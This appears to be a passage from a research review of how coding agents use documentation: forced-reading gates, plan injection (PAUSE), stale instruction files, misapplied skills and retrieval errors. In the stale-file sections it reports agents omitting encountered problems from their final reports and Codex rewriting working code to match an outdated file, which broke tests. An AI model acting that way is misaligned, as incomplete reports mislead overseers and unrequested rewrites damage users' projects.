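PAUSE raised the share of tasks the agent solved by 14.8 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and by 14.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Patel and colleagues write such point gains with a plain percent sign in their summary, but the agent actually solved 29% more tasks on Verified and 52% more on Multilingual.

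PAUSE beat LivePlan by 3.2 and 3.7 points, but these leads could be due to chance (p = 0.11 and 0.18), so the evidence that it is more effective than rule-based alarms is weak. PAUSE scored lower than SICA, but that difference could also be due to chance, and PAUSE spent only 11% and 15% as much on advice. On Verified, PAUSE also raised the resolve rate in two other harnesses, from 45.4% to 62.2% in OpenHands and from 37.0% to 43.0% in Pi.

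### Is it the pause or the plan?

A separate experiment shows that stopping the agent does very little by itself. Patel and colleagues took recorded failures from OpenHands, restored each run to the agent's last explicit reasoning step before its first source edit, and let the agent continue with different kinds of help.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-Coder: failures repaired, of 223 | Devstral-Small: failures repaired, of 174 |
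|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| A request to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8% | 9.8% |
| A plan from its own model | 5.4% | 11.5% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| A plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| A plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4% | 30.5% |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the stronger model, and a weaker planner can do harm. On 178 tasks that the agent had originally solved, continuing without a plan broke 10, continuing with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans also broke 10, and continuing with Qwen3-30B-Thinking's plans broke 26.

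The planner could draw only on the transcript and its own stored knowledge. If the agent had not opened a manual or contribution guide, PAUSE did not supply it. The fixes for these benchmark tasks are public, and Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the planner may have seen some of them in training. They did not test GPT-5.6 Sol working alone, so we don't know how many of the repairs it already knew or could have worked out without the agent's investigation. PAUSE therefore provides evidence about when to give an agent advice, but almost none about whether making it read documentation would help.

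Even the evidence about timing is thin. Using the same recorded failures, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol write a plan at four different points. On the 161 tasks with results for all four, they found:

| When the agent received the plan | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| After 20% of its actions | 26.7% |
| At its last reasoning step before the first source edit | 34.8% |
| Immediately before the first source edit | 31.1% |
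| After 90% of its actions | 31.1% |

None of the other points differed significantly from the last reasoning step. The closest to significance was the earliest (p = 0.12), where the planner had seen little of the investigation. In a further test on 29 tasks, intervening at the first source edit and at a later one each repaired 15. The live version of PAUSE intervenes at the edit itself (the third row), which did no better here than waiting until 90% of the run was over. The first edit is a convenient signal because a harness can recognise it without calling a model, but these results don't show that it is the best moment to intervene.

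### When does the guidance arrive?

A harness meant to give guidance before the first edit may not always do so. *Before the First Edit* (Thupakula, 2026) separates five events that are easy to confuse: a run is assigned to a policy, the agent makes a request that the policy covers, the gate triggers, the plan is delivered, and the code changes.

He applied these distinctions to the runs that Patel and colleagues released. On Verified, the gate triggered in 465 of 500 runs in SWE-agent and 486 in OpenHands, but in only 261 in Pi, 260 of which contain a plan. This may explain much of PAUSE's smaller gain in Pi. Pi solved 30 extra tasks, which is about 12 per 100 plans if the runs without a plan gained nothing, compared with 16 in SWE-agent and 17 in OpenHands. A gate tied to one editing tool may not cover every change that an agent makes.

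Thupakula also ran his own agents and recorded the state of every Python file before and after each action. In the last of these experiments, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B wrote both the plans and the code for 76 runs on 19 tasks. Half the runs had a gate on edit requests, and the other half had a gate on the agent's first request of any kind. Only 15 runs, on seven tasks, changed any source code, short of his target of 20. Guidance arrived before the first change in all 15.

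That result mostly confirms that the gates worked as designed, because all those first changes went through an editing tool that both gates covered. Seven of the 15 changed versions passed the tests that Thupakula ran, but four of those seven were tested on incomplete lists of tests. Every run in this experiment had a gate, so there were no ungated repairs to compare these with. Thupakula concludes that the data do not show a benefit to repairs.

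### A gate that does force reading

The closest test of forced reading against free choice comes from searching for scientific papers. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave an agent 540 questions, each describing one paper that it had to identify. In 277 of the agent's 407 failures with ordinary keyword search, the right paper appeared in the results but the agent never looked inside it.

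The remedy was a read-first gate, which required the agent to look inside at least one paper after each search before searching again or answering. If the agent tried to move on, the harness instead searched the text of the highest-ranked paper the agent had not yet examined. With the gate, the agent looked inside papers 27.4% more often, but it answered 133 questions (24.6%) correctly, the same number as without the gate. It answered 60 questions correctly only with the gate and 60 others only without it.

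Most of the extra reading was of the wrong papers. The harness forced 1,720 looks inside papers, and 22 (1.3%) were at the right one. The agent chose another 3,478 itself, and 381 (11%) were at the right one. The forced looks were already less likely to succeed, because the gate acted only when the agent had decided to move on. Still, the agent's own choices were much better than following the search ranking. Even with the gate, the agent failed 273 times without looking inside the right paper when it was in the search results, almost as often as without the gate.

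Li and Zhao ran each condition once, so some of the 60 gains and 60 losses may be variation between runs, and the true effect could be anywhere from about four points worse to four points better. The result also applies only partly to coding, because a harness can usually identify a project's contribution guide by its file name, while a gate on search results has to predict which document matters. Forcing an agent to open the guide should therefore waste less effort, at least on tasks where its rules apply.

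### The missing comparison

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of forced reading, free choice and trained choice on the same coding tasks. PAUSE compares a plan with no plan, and Thupakula's gates all deliver plans. Li and Zhao compare forced reading with free choice, but their tasks are searches for papers and they don't include a trained agent. SelSkill compares an agent before and after training in when to open skills, but it does not test one that is required to open them, and its tasks are not real software projects.

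A fair test would start from one model and run every task in all three conditions. Only some tasks would require a document, because an agent that always reads would look best if they all did. The score would have to reflect whether the agent followed project rules as well as whether it passed hidden tests, and the researchers would need to record how much each agent read.

Such a test would also have to be large. Outcomes changed between the two conditions on 22% of Li and Zhao's questions and 26% of the tasks in PAUSE's OpenHands test. If about a quarter of tasks change outcome between two ways of reading, 500 tasks with one run each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about six percentage points. Detecting a three-point difference would take about 2,000 tasks.

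## When does reading make the result worse?

Forcing an agent to open a document guarantees only that the text enters its context. The text may be outdated, poorly suited to the task, irrelevant, or already known to the model. Any of these problems can raise *h* or *c* in the value-of-reading formula, where *h* is the chance that reading spoils a right answer and *c* is the cost of reading. Each problem needs its own remedy, and forced reading worsens some far more than others.

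### The document is out of date

Instruction files go out of date easily because nothing breaks when they do. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an existing documentation checker on the instruction files of 356 public projects to find references to functions, files and other code elements that had disappeared since the developers added the instruction file. The checker flagged at least one outdated reference in 23.0% of the projects. This figure is rough because only 32 of the 50 flagged references they inspected by hand were clearly outdated, and the checker misses references added in later edits. Only 1.3% of the references that the checker could verify had gone out of date.

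Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, tested what an outdated line does to an agent. They searched GitHub for active projects whose AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file named a path that a later change had moved. The line also had to tell the agent to do something, and the project needed tests that would run. A script compared the paths in the files with each project's history, two coding agents reviewed the matches, and the researchers checked the remaining criteria. Three lines qualified:

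- a command for running some of the tests in pyflow, a tool that analyses Python programs
- the location of an interface in cog, a tool for packaging machine-learning models
- a procedure for adding a component to aghub, a project written in Rust

The researchers planted 22 bugs in these projects and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix each one in Claude Code, with the line unchanged, corrected or removed. They repeated each combination five to seven times, for a total of 732 runs.

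| Outdated line | Used the old path: line unchanged | Used the old path: line removed | Fixed the bug: line unchanged | Fixed the bug: line corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 1 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 79 of 80 |
| Location | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 84 of 84 | 84 of 84 |
| Procedure | 55 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 79 of 80 | 77 of 80 |

Agents followed an outdated line in the documentation when the task led them to it. Agents fixing a bug in pyflow finished by running the tests, so nearly every run used the old test command. No cog task required the file that the outdated line named. In aghub, agents went to the old folder in 39 of 40 runs when the bug report was vague, and in 16 of 40 when it named the faulty function. No run used an old path after the researchers corrected the line.

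The outdated test command added little work. Sonnet typically needed 7.8 tool calls with it and 5.8 with the corrected one, the only difference in effort that the study could detect. But the failed command often appeared to succeed, because the agents piped its output through a second program to keep only the last lines, and the harness then reported success even though the command had found no tests. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check of the fix ran no tests.

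Agents recovered in 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, but only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the problem. None of the reports suggested correcting the line, and no agent edited an instruction file. Nobody had asked for that, but the next run will run into the same problem.

Outdated conventions can do more damage, because following them may not cause an error that alerts the agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file set one convention and the existing code followed another, such as printing messages instead of logging them. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project twice. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed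 the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness delivers the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to give less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, saying that existing code takes precedence when it disagrees with the documentation and that the agent should report each conflict. Agents followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, stopped rewriting it and passed the tests in all 160 runs.

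However, the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team has written down a new convention but has not yet changed its old modules, the same sentence would make the agent copy the old style. Xu and Wu suggest a better distinction between rules, such as running the tests before committing, which an agent should obey, and descriptions of the code, which it can check against the code. The extra sentence also made both agents report the conflicts they found, so a person could decide which source was wrong.

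A script can check paths and function names, and Treude and Baltes note that theirs can run automatically whenever the project changes. Correcting an outdated line is better than deleting it, because agents sometimes guessed the old folder in aghub even without the line, and Sonnet needed as many tool calls with no test command as with the outdated one. For libraries, the remedy is to provide documentation for the installed version, although *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) warns that a model may not follow correct documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training.

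Forced reading makes an outdated rule more harmful, because every run then sees it. This already happens with instruction files, which the harness always loads. A gate that also made the agent read the existing code would probably not help, because in Xu and Wu's test Claude Code read the code and still followed the instruction file.

### The document fits the topic but not the task

An agent can also go wrong with an accurate document. *Demystifying Agent Skills* compared runs in 528 matched sets. Each set had one run without help, one with a record of earlier runs and one with a skill distilled from that record. The agents were Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model labeled how each run succeeded or failed. It applied the label "skill guidance misapplied or ignored" to 10.0% of the runs with a skill and 0.8% of the runs without help.

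That gap exists partly by definition, since an agent can't misapply a skill it doesn't have, and the 0.8% is presumably labelling error. The broader categories are more informative. Skills reduced failures in carrying out or checking the work, such as a broken setup or the wrong output format, from 197 runs to 124. But they increased failures in applying guidance or staying within limits such as time, from 19 runs to 78. The net effect was 14 fewer failed runs out of 528.

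The 10.0% may be higher than it would be for well-written skills, because the researchers built some of theirs entirely from failed runs. Agents did worse with those skills than with no help in all six combinations of agent and benchmark.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for the causes of such failures. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness on tasks from the benchmarks *SkillsBench* (2026) and SWE-Skills-Bench, and added public skills with descriptions similar to those of the skills the benchmarks supplied. They counted a failure as caused by a skill if the agent solved the same task without a skill or with a different one, and discarded cases with weak evidence. This left 125 failures. For 38 of these, the comparison was a run with no skill.

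| Effect of the skill | Failures |
|---|---|
| The agent got a required part of the task wrong or left it out, or got stuck in procedure | 86 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent worked in a different software environment from the one used for grading | 13 |
| The agent wrongly judged from the skill's description whether it applied to the task | 2 |

In one case, the agent had to write a demonstration program that answers questions using retrieved text. Users had to be able to set the size and overlap of the text passages, the number of passages to retrieve and the parameters of the language model. The skill's example showed settings for retrieval but none for the model, and the agent likewise provided only the retrieval settings. In the comparison run, the agent included a setting for the model's name, so the task was within its ability.

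The remedy is to check the document against the task, which is different from comparing it with the code. Dong and colleagues propose that a harness list a task's required fields, paths and output formats and warn the agent when a skill conflicts with them, but they have not tested this. They also advise people who write skills to separate requirements from examples. *SkillAligner* (2026) instead rewrites the skill for each task. In its online shopping example, an agent without a skill bought the right kind of speaker. With a skill that recommended short search queries, the agent dropped the product type from its search and bought an ordinary soundbar.

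Forced reading would probably make this problem worse. The agents in Dong and colleagues' study could decline to load a skill, which may be why so few failures came from completely irrelevant skills. Forced reading would remove that choice. It could also make the agent read the document before it understands the task, as in Vercel's anecdote, where an agent opened the skill first and then missed the project's configuration file.

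### The search returns the wrong passage

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse an agent performs when it has to find documentation instead of receiving it. The main test has 1,670 tasks built around 856 new or changed functions from 20 Python libraries. Each task is a program with a gap that the model must fill by calling the right function. The test includes only tasks that the model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, had failed three times without documentation and that a stronger model could solve with documentation.

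Given full information about the right function, the model solved 71.4% of the tasks. Given the five best-matching passages from a search, it solved 51.0%. The search sometimes missed the function, which explains part of the gap. But on 960 tasks where the search found it in all four settings compared, the model still did 6.4 points worse than with the information supplied directly. The search may have returned only some of the information about the function, or the other passages may have distracted the model. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but one way to do so would be to add four irrelevant passages to the complete information.

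Retrieved code can also introduce errors. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation Using Programming Knowledge Graphs*, Seddik, Seddik and colleagues (2026) gave models related code from a collection of 115,000 Python functions and had them solve short programming problems. The table shows how the errors of three small models changed on the MBPP problem set when a search supplied blocks of code.

| Model | Wrong output | Undefined name | Wrong type | All errors |
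|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 7B | 198 to 147 | 51 to 64 | 11 to 8 | 265 to 244 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 180 to 162 | 138 to 65 | 28 to 37 | 357 to 269 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 135 to 146 | 64 to 78 | 4 to 16 | 208 to 249 |

StarCoder2 also made 18 indentation errors with retrieved code and none without it. Seddik and colleagues suggest that copying the retrieved code disrupted the indentation, and that the type errors came from code written for other kinds of input. These models wrote each answer in one pass. A coding agent can run its code, so indentation and type errors would mostly just slow it down, but wrong output may go undetected unless a test covers the case.

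Better search is the obvious remedy, and the results depend heavily on how much text the search returns at a time. On another set of problems, HumanEval, five small models averaged 49.0% without retrieval, 34.8% when a keyword search returned whole question-and-answer entries, and 55.0% when it returned single blocks of code. Filtering the results can help too. *Beyond "What to Retrieve"* (2026) tested an uncertainty score for retrieved functions. When a wrongly retrieved function was compared with a correctly retrieved one, the wrong one was scored as more uncertain 74% to 79% of the time. The test was small, and such a filter can't supply a function that the search missed.

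Seddik and colleagues also generated several answers to each problem, with and without retrieval, and had a program discard those that crashed and choose the remaining answer most similar to the question. This raised the average on MBPP from 45.4% without retrieval to 60.6%. However, some of the gain probably comes from having several answers to choose from, since the single-answer methods had only one attempt.

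Better search cannot prevent every failure, because models can fail even with the right documentation. In *Learning from Execution* (2026), models received exactly the documentation they needed for private libraries and still solved fewer than 60% of the tasks on the first attempt. Training can help models use documentation better. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on tasks about other functions, and its success rate with full documentation rose from 71.3% to between 82.8% and 85.3%. Without the documentation, the fine-tuned models solved at most 2.3% of the tasks, so they still needed it after training.

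Forced reading makes this problem worse when the agent must read search results, as with Li and Zhao's gate, because it then reads more wrong passages. Requiring it to read a named file avoids the search.

### The agent already knew the answer

If a model would already get the answer right, reading a document can only add work or make the answer worse. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of the 164 HumanEval problems without retrieval, and between 94.5% and 95.1% with the search methods that Seddik and colleagues tried. The loss is only two or three problems and could be chance, but the model had very little room to improve.

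Reading often slows the agent down. Dong and colleagues found 182 cases in which the agent passed both with and without a skill, or with either of two skills, but one skill increased both token use and running time and more than doubled at least one of them. In 114 of these cases, the skill led the agent to do extra work, most often repeated testing and checking. The skill's text accounted for the increase in 46 cases, and fragile software that the agent had to install or repair accounted for the other 22.

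Some of the extra checking may have been worthwhile. The researchers included only pairs in which both runs passed, so they left out any run where checking turned a failure into a success. A developer who deleted every testing step from a skill because of these figures might cause failures that outweigh the time saved.

Reading can also lead an agent to replace a good approach with a worse one. *SkillsBench* audited tasks on which agents did worse with skills. In some, a general recipe displaced a better method that the agent would have used by itself, which lowered success by 1.9 to 7.4 percentage points. In others, a skill led the agent to use a heavy procedure when a simple one would have worked. Similarly, documentation harmed calls to common functions in Jain and colleagues' tests.

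The remedy is to abstain, either by not reading the document or by not offering it, as SkillApt does. *SkillsVote* (2026) tested choosing skills for each task before the agent sees any, using the hard tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. When agents could see all of an early library with few skills, the tasks that improved added 3.3 points to the average and those that got worse subtracted 6.7. With selection, the gains and losses were both 6.0 points. *SkillsVote* describes selection mainly as a noise filter, but here it nearly doubled the gains and barely reduced the losses. With a more developed library, selection raised the gains from 11.3 points to 15.3 and reduced the losses from 3.3 to 2.0.

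Forced reading aggravates this problem the most, because the agent can't choose not to read. The harm is limited if the text is short and the agent can ignore it, but greater if the text is a skill that prescribes a procedure, because the agent may carry out every step.

### Which of these studies could help estimate *h*?

Estimating *h* requires finding tasks that the agent gets right without the document, then counting how many it gets wrong with the document. *NovelAPIBench* can't provide this because it includes only tasks that the model had failed. It is more useful for estimating *q*, the chance that reading fixes an error, which was about 0.71 with the right information and 0.51 with search. Dong and colleagues' 38 failures relative to runs without a skill are the kind of event *h* measures, but calculating a rate also requires the number of tasks that the agent solved without a skill.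 The matched runs in *Demystifying Agent Skills* could supply both numbers.

In Seddik and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 158 HumanEval problems without retrieval and 155 with retrieved blocks of code. Retrieval spoiled three right answers if it fixed none of the six problems that the model had failed, and nine if it fixed all six. So *h* was between about 0.02 and 0.06 on this set, and the results for each problem would give the exact figure.

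Chance is a bigger problem for agents because their results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent solves a task 80% of the time whether or not it reads a document. If a researcher compares one run without the document to one run with it, the agent will succeed without it and fail with it in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the pairs. Dividing by 0.8 gives *h* = 0.2, although the document has no effect. The 0.03 from SkillApt's data also rests on one run each way, so it may include some chance reversals.

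A researcher can correct for this by running the agent twice without the document and counting how often a right answer becomes wrong anyway. The PAUSE experiment had such a control, and continuing without a plan broke as many solved tasks as continuing with GPT-5.6 Sol's plans. *EconSkills* compared web agents with and without a skill matched to the task, using three runs in each condition. Success rose in 27 of 100 pairs and fell in 12. Without the extra control, some of those 12 drops could still be due to chance.

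The studies of outdated files estimate only the harm when the document is wrong on a point that matters. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no harm from outdated paths. Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated line and in 242 of 244 without it. In Xu and Wu's study of outdated conventions, Codex failed the tests in 17 of 80 runs, compared with none when it had the sentence that gives the code precedence. If the runs with that sentence stand in for runs without the file, *h* was about 0.21 for Codex. It was zero for Claude Code, but only because the tests accepted code in the outdated style. If a project counts that style as a mistake, *h* was high for both agents.

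To get the *h* of an ordinary instruction file, these figures must be multiplied by the chance that a task depends on an outdated line. If one task in 50 did, outdated conventions would contribute about 0.004 to *h* for Codex when only tests count. None of these studies measures how often tasks depend on outdated lines. Treude and Baltes counted outdated references in files, but the cog runs showed that such a reference does no harm if no task needs it.
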